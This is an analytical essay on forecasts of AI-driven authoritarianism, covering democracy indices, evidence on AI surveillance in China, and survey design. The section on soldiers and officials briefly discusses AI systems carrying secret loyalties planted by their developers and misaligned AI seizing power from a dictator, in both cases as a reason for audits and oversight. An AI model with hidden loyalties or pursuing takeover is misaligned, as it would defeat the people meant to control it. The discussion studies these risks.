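The EIU scores 167 countries from 0 to 10 on their elections, functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. Countries that score below 4 are authoritarian, according to the rules of the Manifold prediction market *Will 40% of world’s population or more live in authoritarian regimes*. "Hybrid regimes" come next, and democracies start at 6. Romania's score rose from 5.99 to 6.11 in EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), enough to move it from a hybrid regime to a "flawed democracy".

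The United States scored 7.65 and India 6.96, so both scores could fall a long way without changing the panel's count of authoritarian economies. If the American score fell to 4.1, the country would be a hybrid regime, but the count would still be two. The overall score can also change little when one part of a political system gets much worse. The American score for the functioning of government fell from 6.43 to 5.71 in 2025, its lowest since the index began, while the overall score fell by only 0.2.

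The count can also change without any change of government. If the question refers to the ten largest economies in 2040, Brazil could overtake Russia and reduce the number of authoritarian countries to one. This is realistic because the economies at the bottom of the top ten are close in size and exchange rates can reorder them. Three of today's eight democracies would then have to become authoritarian for the count to reach four. An authoritarian newcomer would raise the count instead, but the largest candidates, such as Saudi Arabia, are much further from the top ten.

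The panel's count also does not reflect economic growth within the top ten. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Shifting Economic Power Balance Topple Democracy?* gives larger economies more weight in a measure of global democracy and finds a clear decline since 1999, mostly because China and other non-democratic states have grown richer. If AI doubled the size of China's economy without changing any government, that measure would fall again, but the panel's count would stay at two.

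The count does not change if a country that is already authoritarian becomes much more repressive, or if it becomes much less repressive but stays below the threshold. The EIU classed 61 countries with 39.2% of the world's people as authoritarian in 2025, according to KBEW 98 Country's *EIU Democracy Index 2025*, and 59 of them are outside the ten largest economies. AI might matter most in these countries. *AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding* describes a pilot index of the danger that penalises authoritarian states more heavily than democracies at the same level of AI capability, on the reasoning that even basic AI can help to concentrate power where few institutions resist it.

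The starting count might also depend on the index used. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, draws on over 4,200 scholars and other country experts for the data behind its *Democracy Report 2026*. For some years it has classed India as an "electoral autocracy", a country that holds elections without enough freedom or fairness for them to be democratic. By that standard, three of the ten largest economies are already autocracies. V-Dem's category is broader than the EIU's authoritarian one, so the EIU hasn't necessarily misclassified India. But a forecaster who classes India as V-Dem does will think fewer countries need to become autocratic for the count to reach four.

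### How often established democracies fail

To judge whether 7% per country is reasonable, a forecaster can start from past cases, but the answer depends heavily on which records they use.

The longest historical record gives the least reassurance about democracy's future. Dictatorship was the usual form of government for about five thousand years after the first states appeared. Democracy became common only in the last two hundred years, with a major reversal during that time. Some Greek city-states were close to democratic for a couple of centuries before the trend toward democracy died out there, so two centuries of growth are weak evidence that democracy will last.

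As a rough rule, if a trend has lasted T years and the present is equally likely to be any moment in its life, the chance that it lasts at least t more years is T / (T + t). Democracy has lasted about 200 years, so its chance of surviving the next 14 is 200/214, or 93%, which leaves a 7% chance of a general reversal by 2040. The chance of a reversal over the next thousand years is 83%. Someone can therefore expect democracy to disappear eventually and still think that most of today's democracies will survive to 2040.

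The rule doesn't account for what is known about why democracy spread. If industrial economies favour democracy, as many political economists think, the farming kingdoms of earlier millennia are a poor guide to the future of Germany or Japan. This reason for optimism would weaken if AI took away the bargaining power that industrial work gave ordinary people.

The record since 1945 looks much better, at least for rich countries. *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman 2023) finds that the share of countries that are democracies remains close to its all-time high and that the recent decline isn't unusual by historical standards. Treisman attributes the decline largely to low incomes and young institutions in many of the newer democracies. An earlier version, *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman 2021), estimates that the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States is extremely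 low, and far lower than it was in any democracy that has failed.

Age also seems to protect democracies. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* calculates that new democracies have about a 25% chance of becoming dictatorships within ten years, while every democracy that reached age 50 was still a democracy ten years later. The eight countries in the panel's question have all been democracies for about half a century or longer. The result for older democracies depends on the age cutoff, though, since Venezuela had held competitive elections for more than forty years before it became authoritarian.

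Skeptonomics also argues that this record contains less information than it seems to. Democracies tend to fail in clusters, among neighbours and in the same period, so a decade of calm in both France and Italy doesn't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose the record contained 200 ten-year periods in old democracies with no failures. Laplace's rule would put the risk at 1/202 for the next ten-year period, which is about 0.7% by 2040. If the periods were clustered and provided only as much evidence as 20 independent ones, the rule would give 1/22, or about 6% by 2040. The same record could therefore support a risk close to the panel's implied minimum or one about ten times lower.

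Even the higher figure gives only about a 9% chance that two or more of the eight would fall, if their risks were independent. A shared cause could raise this considerably. But the record predates advanced AI, and a forecaster who starts from the lower figure and ends at 25% must believe that rapid progress would make established democracies much more fragile.

### Forecasts from the current decline

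Other forecasters give more weight to recent years, but the main indices disagree about what happened in them. The EIU found that democracy had stabilised in 2025 after eight years of decline, with almost three-quarters of countries improving or staying the same. Democracy Without Borders contrasts this with V-Dem's finding that democracy had fallen to about its 1978 level and Freedom House's report of a twentieth consecutive year of declining freedom. International Liberty Institute's *Democracy Erosion Study* (2026) cites V-Dem's figure that 41% of the world's people live in countries moving towards autocracy, including the United Kingdom and the United States.

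The difference arises partly because one measure counts countries and the other counts people. India and the United States both fell on the EIU's index. They are only two of the 167 countries it covers, but they have more than a fifth of the world's population. The answer to the panel's question depends more on what happens in large countries than on the average country's score.

If the latest changes continued in a straight line, the count would be three. India lost 0.33 points in 2025 and would drop below 4 in 2034 if it lost as much every year. The United States lost 0.2 points and, at that rate, would still score about 4.65 in 2040, which would make it a hybrid regime. Most of the other six are far from the threshold. Canada's score rose to 9.08, and France moved back into the index's highest category, "full democracy".

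One year's change is a poor basis for a 15-year forecast, as expert ratings of American democracy show. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump’s America* (2025) reports that the ratings fell from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 53 the following April. At that pace they would have reached zero by the end of 2026. Instead they levelled off, and its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) found in July 2026 that the experts thought democracy had partly recovered.

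Short-run forecasts show a similar change. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* describes a measure that combines forecasts on 153 questions about American democracy, such as whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot. A higher score means a greater threat. The forecast score for 2027–28 peaked at 47% in late 2025, then fell to 39%. This support for the experts' view is not fully independent, because Bright Line Watch also chose the questions.

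The EIU says that the courts limited the American decline in 2025. It warns of a "democratic plunge" if nobody challenges the administration's attempts to increase its control, but would be surprised if the United States became even a hybrid regime. Declines can speed up once they begin. The EIU notes that countries with the largest falls since 2011 usually got worse in at least three of its five categories, whereas many of the biggest improvers improved notably in only one. Since the index began, 13 countries have gone from hybrid to authoritarian and only seven have gone the other way. None of the eight democracies is a hybrid regime today, so each would have to pass through the hybrid stage before becoming authoritarian.

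### Other forecasts of democracy and AI

Few other forecasts connect AI with types of government. The closest is a Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (will_aldred, 2024). The median answer from 36 forecasters was about 13%, with the middle half of the combined forecast between 8.5% and 27%.

The 13% is probably the share of people in liberal democracies, which have strong protections for individual rights as well as free elections. Metaculus forecasters put the population of these countries at 1.09 billion in 2025, which is also about 13% of humanity. On that reading, the typical forecaster expects AGI to leave the share roughly unchanged after five years, and sees a fair chance that it will double. If the 13% instead covered democracies of every kind, it would be a collapse from 45.4% in 2023, the EIU figure given in Manifold's *Will half of the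 world’s population or more live in democracies*.

Two Metaculus forecasts for 2040 make no assumption about AI. *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021) had a median of 52.5% from 29 forecasters. On a second question, about the United States' score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, the median of 55 forecasters was 7.08, with a one-in-four chance of a score below 6.26. A score of 6.26 would still count as a democracy on the index, more than two points above the authoritarian category. These forecasters could still give the United States a small chance of becoming authoritarian, but their median forecast was a modest decline.

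Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, gave a 6% chance of a much larger collapse. Their market, *Will the majority of Western democracies cease to be de facto democratic*, asked whether most of 30 Western countries would drop out of the EIU's two democratic categories by the 2033 edition. If the countries' fates were independent, each would need about a 38% chance of dropping out to produce that figure, which hardly anyone would accept for Ireland or New Zealand. Either the traders thought a common cause could bring down many democracies together, or so few people were betting that nobody had much reason to correct the estimate.

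## How AI could strengthen or weaken autocratic rule

AI could push several democracies into autocratic rule together only by changing something that rulers or citizens depend on. It could make repression easier, replace soldiers and officials who might disobey, reduce the need for citizens' work, or give rulers better information. It could also help people who want to remove a ruler. Researchers have measured the effect on repression in some detail, but the case for the other effects rests mostly on argument and historical comparison.

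### Cheaper repression

A government that wants to prevent protests has to find out who is organising them, which takes a lot of work. Suppose the residents of a city send 50 million messages a day and a police officer can read 1,000. Reading them all would take 50,000 officers. If software picks out the 5,000 most suspicious messages, five officers can read them. The software will miss some dissidents and flag some innocent people, but these mistakes may not matter to a police force that never has to justify them in court.

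The best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines data on 9,267 news events between 2014 and 2020, in which people protested, made demands or threatened action such as a boycott, with about three million government purchasing contracts. Of these contracts, 28,023 were between public security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI. One city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

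The researchers first looked at whether unrest leads the police to buy AI. When a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. A fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so they also used the weather, which affects whether people gather in the streets. An algorithm searched 18 weather measurements for combinations that predicted local unrest, especially on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest that the weather helped to cause led to larger purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

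It is harder to show that the purchases work, because police buy the most AI where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore compared how much unrest different places had when the weather favoured it. Their main estimate, with all quantities in standard deviations from the average, was:

unrest = 0.918 × weather − 0.008 × AI stock − 0.227 × weather × AI stock

A place's AI stock is the amount of facial-recognition AI that its police had bought by the previous quarter. The full version of the analysis also adjusts for the place, the quarter and local income. When the weather is one standard deviation more favourable to unrest, a place with an average AI stock has 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. A place with one standard deviation more AI has only about 0.68 more, so the AI removes roughly a quarter of the weather's effect. One standard deviation more of both AI and high-resolution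 cameras removes more than half of it, but cameras alone don't effectively suppress unrest.

AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the police had no clear effect on unrest. This counts against the explanation that well-run local governments both buy more technology and have fewer protests.

By the same formula, one standard deviation more AI is associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest in average weather. The study is therefore better evidence that AI shrinks the peaks of unrest than that it lowers the average level. Rulers probably fear the peaks most, but the researchers measured local unrest, not the survival of the national government, and they don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. The estimate of 0.227 is also fairly uncertain, with a standard error of 0.115.

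Repression may also improve the technology. In the two years after a company won its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, a rise of 48.6%. Some of these products were for commercial customers, and the company became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that an autocratic government and its AI industry can strengthen each other. They add that this isn't inevitable, because companies may innovate less if they fear the government will seize their property.

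Exports could carry the effect to other countries. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of the sales and American companies 215. Established democracies bought more than other countries, averaging 18 deals each compared with 8.5. But autocracies and weak democracies bought more than their imports of other advanced technology would predict, and they were especially likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest.

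Those purchases coincided with a wider decline in the buyers' political institutions. This doesn't show that surveillance AI caused the decline, because a government that is cracking down may buy cameras, jail journalists and weaken the courts at the same time. The researchers found no erosion of elections in established democracies that bought Chinese systems.

Both studies mainly concern facial recognition and end by 2021, so they can't show what a government could do with AI that reads and summarises everything its citizens write. Such AI might be a much more powerful tool for censorship.

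### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Even a dictator with excellent surveillance needs people to make arrests. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, says in an interview with Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that this dependence on people limits a leader's power. Soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and civil servants can question or delay orders of doubtful legality. But developers could build AI systems that obey completely, and a president could then replace soldiers with drones and robots, and officials with software. The head of an AI company could also direct millions of AI systems in an attempt to take political power.

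Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the 2022 tournament and is now also at Forethought, makes a similar point in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She argues that anyone who wants to launch a coup or invade a country needs many willing helpers, which limits how abhorrent the project can be.

AI could make a plot easier to keep secret by reducing the number of people it needs. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If AI cuts the number to 20, the chance rises to 82%. Real plotters recruit people they trust, so a group of 1,000 would have better odds than one in 23,000, but still much worse odds than a group of 20.

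Nobody has yet taken over a country with an automated army, so there is no direct test of this argument. *AI-tocracy* offers a little indirect evidence. It found that a year after Chinese police departments bought facial-recognition AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and desk jobs made up a larger share of the new posts. AI can evidently replace some patrol work, but that is still far from replacing the officers who would have to fire on a crowd.

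A ruler who replaces people with AI also has to worry about whether the AI is loyal. It might be misaligned, or its developer might have secretly trained it to serve someone else. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with the task and couldn't easily use people to control it, which would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. This danger might deter a cautious dictator, but not one who wrongly believed the system was loyal. Citizens wouldn't regain their freedom if the AI took over from the dictator.

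Davidson most firmly supports transparency, and wants AI companies to reveal much more about how they train and test their systems. He also thinks it is critical that any AI that replaces government officials doesn't obey every instruction. Hadshar suggests auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and giving several branches of government access to the best ones, so that the legislature and the courts would have AI as capable as the president's.

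Some of these safeguards move power from one group to another. Hadshar points out that audits could stop a company from planting a secret loyalty in its AI systems for use in a coup, but could also stop a well-meaning company from adding a way to disable its systems if a government abused them. Government oversight of AI companies makes a corporate coup less likely but gives officials more power that they could misuse. The safeguards also depend on courts, legislatures or companies that the leader doesn't already control. They could protect a democracy, but an established dictator would have no reason to accept them.

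### Whether democracy depends on the value of labour

A ruler might have less reason to respect citizens' rights if AI did their work. For most of history, governments gave few people a say, and von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, reviews research on why this changed. He finds three main reasons why powerful people chose to share power:

- Governments needed large armies, and it was easier to raise them if soldiers got political rights in return. Most European countries introduced universal suffrage around the time of a major war. Citizens also demanded the vote in return for the taxes that paid for wars.
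- Industrial employers needed educated workers, so public schooling and other policies that helped the poor began to appeal to the rich as well.
- As economies grew and became more equal, the rich had less to fear from the taxes that a poor majority might vote for. Owners who could move their money abroad had even less to fear.

He gives little weight to the theory that rulers shared power because they feared an armed public. Gun ownership correlates only weakly with democracy across countries. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet they needed NATO's air force to help them overthrow Muammar Gaddafi.

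AI could weaken all three reasons. Drones could replace soldiers, and software could replace educated workers. If a few people owned most of the computer chips and data, the rich would also lose more from redistribution and try harder to prevent it. If they succeeded, inequality would grow and they would have still more to lose. *Tearing at the Seams* suggests this could lead to something like today's Gulf states, where rulers provide services to keep citizens content. Such autocracies might be unusually stable because they would have popular support.

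The comparison with the Gulf states depends on how similar AI is to oil. Owners can't move an oilfield abroad to avoid tax, so they have a strong reason to oppose democracy. Data centres are also hard to move, but a company can copy the software inside them to another country. There is disagreement about whether AI is more like an oilfield or more like an asset that can be moved. Von Knebel also accepts that it is hard to draw general lessons from the history of modern democracy, because it is so recent and has so many possible causes.

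A larger gap in the argument is that citizens may keep the vote for different reasons than the ones that led rulers to grant it. Retired people don't work or serve as soldiers, and democracies don't take away their votes. Norway was already a democracy when companies found large amounts of oil off its coast in 1969, and the oil money hasn't ended free elections there. The Gulf monarchies, by contrast, were not democracies when oil made them rich.

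These examples show that people can keep their rights without being economically essential as individuals, but not what would happen if almost nobody was essential. Retired people have children and former colleagues who still work, and most Norwegians have jobs and pay taxes, so these workers could still strike or refuse to pay. Research that von Knebel cites also provides some evidence on the other side, finding that democracies with oil-based economies are more likely to become authoritarian.

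In the interview, Qureshi objects that people who campaigned for decades to win the vote would be outraged to lose it. Hadshar agrees, and doesn't expect countries like the United States to abolish voting. She worries that elections will continue but decide very little. In her scenario, political parties choose candidates with the help of AI from large technology companies, which is biased towards candidates who support those companies. Nobody has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the most generous payments from the state. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and where to invest.

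This answers only part of the objection, since unhappy voters could still elect a party that promised to break up the companies. The scenario works only if the companies can keep such a party off the ballot or persuade people not to want it. The loss of bargaining power probably isn't enough by itself to end democracy. Such a country might also keep a democratic rating, and so not add to LEAP's count of authoritarian economies.

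Davidson, Hadshar and von Knebel all list Forethought as their affiliation, so their agreement that AI could concentrate power is weaker evidence than if they had reached that view separately.

### What rulers can find out

Autocrats often make decisions with bad information. Officials hide failures to protect their careers, and citizens hide their opinions to avoid punishment. The Soviet government also couldn't process enough information to plan a whole economy well from the centre. Von Knebel thinks better use of information is the historical advantage of democracies that AI is most likely to remove. AI can analyse huge amounts of data in one place, and a government that ignores privacy can collect more data.

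AI would ease the Soviet planners' problem of having too much information to process, but it wouldn't make anyone more honest. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI can mislead autocrats. For example, its data could be misleading. Suppose 30% of citizens oppose the government, but two-thirds of these opponents pretend online to support it. A model that learns from citizens' posts will put opposition at 10%. Analysing a million posts instead of a thousand will make this estimate more precise, but no closer to the truth. If better surveillance then frightens nine-tenths of the opponents into pretending, the estimate will fall to 3% even though nobody has changed their mind.

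Repression could therefore ruin the data that a ruler's AI needs. According to research cited in *AI-tocracy*, censors in China have generally not targeted news of local unrest. Some scholars think this news helps the central government learn about problems that local officials would rather hide. If facial recognition helps local police discourage protests, the central government gets fewer of these warnings.

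An autocrat could get around false statements by tracking behaviour that is harder to fake, such as electricity use or the number of lorries on the roads. This should work well for checking a governor's claims about economic growth. It is less useful for measuring loyalty, because people who go to work and pay their bills may still join a revolt once it looks likely to succeed. *AI-tocracy* measured unrest, not the quality of the government's information, so it can't settle whether AI would solve the autocrat's information problem or make it worse.

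Democracies also depend on information, because voters need to know what their government has done. For *AI and Democracy*, Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026) interviewed 40 people who work on the two subjects, including researchers, campaigners, funders and policy experts. Interviewees worried that deepfakes and poor AI-written material would weaken trust in the media and public institutions. Some also thought AI could help large groups of citizens discuss policy and find common ground.

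Hadshar is more worried about journalists and judges than about the general public. If events and new material arrive too quickly for anyone to follow unaided, journalists and judges will have to use AI to decide what deserves attention. A biased system could then hide abuses of power from the people whose job is to expose them. She expects the bias to be mild enough that people keep using the system, though they might refuse to use one that was obviously biased.

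### Emergencies and slow government

Democratic decisions take time because legislatures debate, courts review and governments consult the people affected. Davidson thinks AI could eventually make technology advance about ten times faster than it has in the past, and political crises might speed up as well. If so, taking a day to decide would set a government back as much as a ten-day delay does now. He doubts that European governments could respond quickly enough if something like Russia's invasion of Ukraine unfolded over a few weeks.

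One response would be to let a single leader decide, which Davidson considers extremely dangerous. Each emergency would give the leader a reason to ask for more power, and leaders don't always give emergency powers back. Democracy could then weaken even if nobody planned a coup.

He prefers to speed up democratic government with AI. For example, two governments negotiating an arms agreement could each explain their needs and limits to an AI system. The systems could examine thousands of possible deals and propose one within a day. Elected leaders would still decide whether to accept it. This would save little time if the slow part was persuading a divided legislature, and the leaders would have to trust that neither system was biased. But it shows that faster events don't have to favour autocrats. A dictator who insists on making every important decision personally could also slow down his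 own government.

### Opposition and competition

People who want to remove a dictator have to organise in large numbers without knowing who else will join them. *AI-tocracy* cites several studies in which earlier technology, such as better communications and social media, supported protest movements and populist parties in a wide range of countries. Hadshar thinks AI could make it easier for a majority to coordinate and push for its own interests, and that this might make the majority much more powerful than it has ever been.

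She also notes that the same tools could help people coordinate a coup. The majority might gain more from them than a dozen plotters, who can already coordinate by meeting in a room. But a government that can read the messages, or block the tools, could remove this advantage. The evidence from Chinese prefectures suggests that surveillance AI has helped the authorities there, although the researchers didn't measure whether protesters had useful AI of their own.

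AI could also help journalists and campaigners expose corruption. The university Cal Poly and the news organisation CalMatters already use it to transcribe Californian legislative hearings and find story ideas. *AI-tocracy* shows what is possible in a much less open country. It linked millions of Chinese government contracts to thousands of companies and used machine learning to classify the companies' software. Similar methods might find overpriced contracts or companies owned by officials' relatives. But they work only while the government publishes its records, and it can stop if the records prove embarrassing.

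Open societies might also use AI better and grow faster than their rivals. According to research that von Knebel cites, countries that become democratic go on to have about 20% higher income per person. A study of 132 countries over 37 years found that autocracies were generally less innovative, but other studies found no such link. Von Knebel sees no strong reason why democracies would keep any lead once AI does most of the inventing. The growth of China's facial-recognition companies after police contracts is another reason to doubt a democratic advantage, at least in technologies that help with political control.

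Competition between countries has helped to end dictatorships. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, and Hadshar thinks the Soviet Union fell partly because rival countries visibly did better. If AI gave one country control of the world, its government would have no rival to defeat or outperform it. She thinks that even if several powers remained, they might use AI to enforce a permanent division of resources, though nobody knows whether such a binding agreement is technically possible.

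### What decides which side gains

AI's effect on autocratic rule depends first on who controls the most capable systems. Davidson thinks it would be very dangerous for China to develop superintelligent AI well before democratic countries did. All the leading AI companies are currently American, and so are most of the data centres they use. This reduces the danger that a foreign autocrat will dominate everyone else. But it increases what an American president or chief executive could gain by seizing power, and it leaves other democracies dependent on the goodwill of the United States.

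Davidson suggests that allied countries reduce that dependence by bargaining for access to the best systems. The Netherlands has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing advanced chips. He also proposes a "kill switch" that would let allies shut down American data centres if the United States broke an agreement to share AI. He thinks this would keep the peace because the United States would know that breaking the agreement meant losing the systems too. However, an American government seems unlikely to accept such an arrangement unless its allies could offer or withhold something it badly needed.

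The effect of AI also depends on how fast its abilities spread. If only a few organisations have the best systems, they have the best chance of taking power from everyone else. Davidson is especially concerned about improvements in software, because a company can make them without building new data centres that the public would notice. The company might also use its best system for its own research without ever releasing it. Rapid spread would make a takeover by one group harder and give opposition movements better tools, but it would also give every existing dictator better surveillance. If autonomous weapons spread too, governments might have to keep citizens content to avoid violent resistance, as von Knebel observes, but terrorists could get the same weapons.

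AI's effects may depend on how a country is already governed. Many of the people Shevin and colleagues interviewed saw AI as an accelerant that could improve institutions that already work well and make existing weaknesses worse. The trade study is consistent with that opinion, since surveillance purchases accompanied institutional decline in autocracies and weak democracies, while elections in established democracies did not erode.

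This difference matters for the forecasts of authoritarian government, because LEAP's count is unlikely to reach four unless some established democracies fall. The evidence on surveillance gives little reason to think AI would bring them down. The main arguments that it could are that AI might replace disobedient officials or make citizens' work unnecessary. Both would require AI far more capable than the facial-recognition systems researchers have studied. Forecasters who find these arguments convincing have good reason to give a much higher probability under rapid AI progress, while those who rely on the measured effects do not.

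## How question wording and the choice of forecasters change the numbers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI risk specialists by researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT. On average, the specialists gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of turning catastrophic by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. The survey counted a worldwide collapse of democracy as a catastrophe, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion. LEAP's median expert gave AI only about a 0.3% chance of causing a global catastrophe by the same year. Much of this more than thirtyfold difference comes from the design of the two surveys.

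### What counts as a catastrophe

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A result of 10% means the average expert put ten points on "catastrophic".

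| | Delphi study | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths needed | More than 1 million | More than 10% of humanity (about 800 million) within five years |
| Other harms that count | More than $100 billion in losses, or harms such as a global collapse of democracy | None |
| What each percentage covers | One of 24 kinds of AI risk | AI as a whole |
| Assumption | No additional precautions against AI risks | None |
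| Average reported | Mean | Median |

The death toll in LEAP's question is 800 times higher than in the other survey's. Suppose a disaster becomes a third as likely each time its death toll rises tenfold. An 800-fold rise is almost three tenfold steps, so a 10% chance of a million deaths would go with about a 0.4% chance of 800 million. The rate is invented, but the example shows that two people with identical beliefs could give answers as far apart as the two surveys' results if each answered a different question.

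The financial threshold may be even easier to reach. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. Five years of American cybercrime losses at the 2025 rate would exceed $100 billion, although AI causes only part of them. A respondent who added up losses over five years would find a catastrophe much more likely than one who imagined a single event.

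Lowering the threshold makes a large difference to LEAP's forecasts. For the smaller AI disaster, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median answers imply roughly a 16% chance by 2031. That is close to the Delphi results, which go up to 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception, hacking or weapons design. But 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million, so the comparison shows that definitions can produce a gap this large, but not that they explain all of it. Saeri and colleagues also cite their looser definition as one reason the 2022 tournament's forecasts for 2030 were so much lower than theirs.

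The assumption of no further precautions matters less. When the experts instead assumed cost-effective precautions, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, still far above LEAP's 0.3%.

Counting each risk separately makes the gap between the surveys look smaller than it is. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the smaller risks could turn catastrophic only together with the largest one, the overall chance would equal that of the largest, 21.5%. The experts did not estimate the overall chance, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high one from the results because the risks are probably correlated.

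The public announcement made the result easier to misread as a 10% chance of a million deaths. University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) quotes one of the researchers describing "at least a 10 per cent chance" of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. An expert could have reached 10% by considering only the financial losses, and the researchers suspect that some experts did focus on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

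The same problem affects the study's result on concentrated power. The experts gave "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" an 18% chance of turning catastrophic without further precautions (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) and 11% with them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* quotes an expert who called it perhaps "the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The category covers economic inequality as well as political power, and the harm could be financial, so the 18% is not an estimate of the chance that AI will bring about autocratic rule. For democracy, the top level of harm was "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", which the researchers concede may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

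### One set of answers, three averages

Means and medians can differ widely even when they summarise the same answers. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is 1%, and the mean is 61.11% ÷ 5, or about 12%. A third option is the geometric mean, which multiplies the five probabilities together and takes the fifth root:

(0.0001 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0087, or about 0.9%

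These five answers have a median of 1% and a mean of 12%, so a survey's published figure depends on which one it reports. The median and the mean also respond differently when one person changes their answer.

| Change to the five forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 12.2% | 0.87% |
| The highest rises from 50% to 90% | 1% | 20.2% | 0.98% |
| The lowest falls from 0.01% to one in a billion | 1% | 12.2% | 0.09% |

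The highest forecast has a large effect on the mean, and the lowest has a large effect on the geometric mean. A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, and seven tournament participants gave that answer for extinction from AI.

Which average is best depends on what it is for. Someone who thinks each of the five forecasters is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because a one-in-five chance that the risk is 50% makes the overall risk at least 10%. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five are trying to measure the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The median best describes what a typical member of the group believes.

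In the Delphi study, experts disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level. A minority of very worried specialists could therefore account for much of the 10%, just as one person accounts for most of the 12% in the example.

### A predicted vote reported as a probability

Researchers can also misdescribe the answers to their own questions. The average expert expected 23% of LEAP panellists to choose the rapid scenario, but LEAP's first report, in 2025, presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

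These can be very different numbers. Imagine an expert who sees a 10% chance of progress so dramatic that 90% of the panel chooses "rapid", and a 90% chance of slower progress, after which 15% still choose it. The expected share is:

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%

This expert would answer "about 23%" while giving rapid progress only a 10% chance. The predicted share would equal the probability only if the whole panel were sure to vote the same way.

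Panellists were to choose the scenario that most closely matched the world at the end of 2030, even if parts of it hadn't happened. If AI became superhuman at mental work but remained clumsy with physical tasks, they might still choose "rapid" because the other two scenarios fitted even less well. So even if the probability that "rapid" would be the closest match really were 23%, the probability that everything in the scenario would happen would be lower.

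A reader pointed out both problems after the report appeared. Another critic, who writes as titotal, raised the confusion between shares and probabilities with the institute, which revised the report to describe the 23% as a predicted share. Titotal later published a full explanation of the error. LEAP's later question about AGI doesn't have this problem, because forecasters give the probability that a majority of panellists will agree that AGI exists.

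### When 1% means almost never

A New York Times journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she said maybe 15%. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, cites the exchange as a sign that even very intelligent people can be bad at using small probabilities, in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

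Karger's explanation is that people mostly deal with fairly common events, so they get little practice telling a 1% chance from a one-in-a-million chance. Asking for percentages may make this worse. Someone who wants to say "almost certainly not" may choose 1% because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero, without meaning that the event would happen once in a hundred tries.

The institute tested this on several hundred members of the public. At first, their median answers were a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 5% chance of extinction from any cause. The researchers then showed the same people eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities. The medians fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for any cause. The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, although the researchers had given the respondents no new argument about AI.

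In a follow-up, the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest remaining probability. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything they had been shown. If so, neither the 2% nor the one in 30 million reliably measures what they believed.

Reference events can also raise an estimate. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her guess to one in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at about one in 50,000. This is only one example, and stings kill people every year, whereas AI has never caused an extinction. Karger suggests testing people on questions that fall between the two, such as how likely lightning will be to kill someone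 in 50 years' time.

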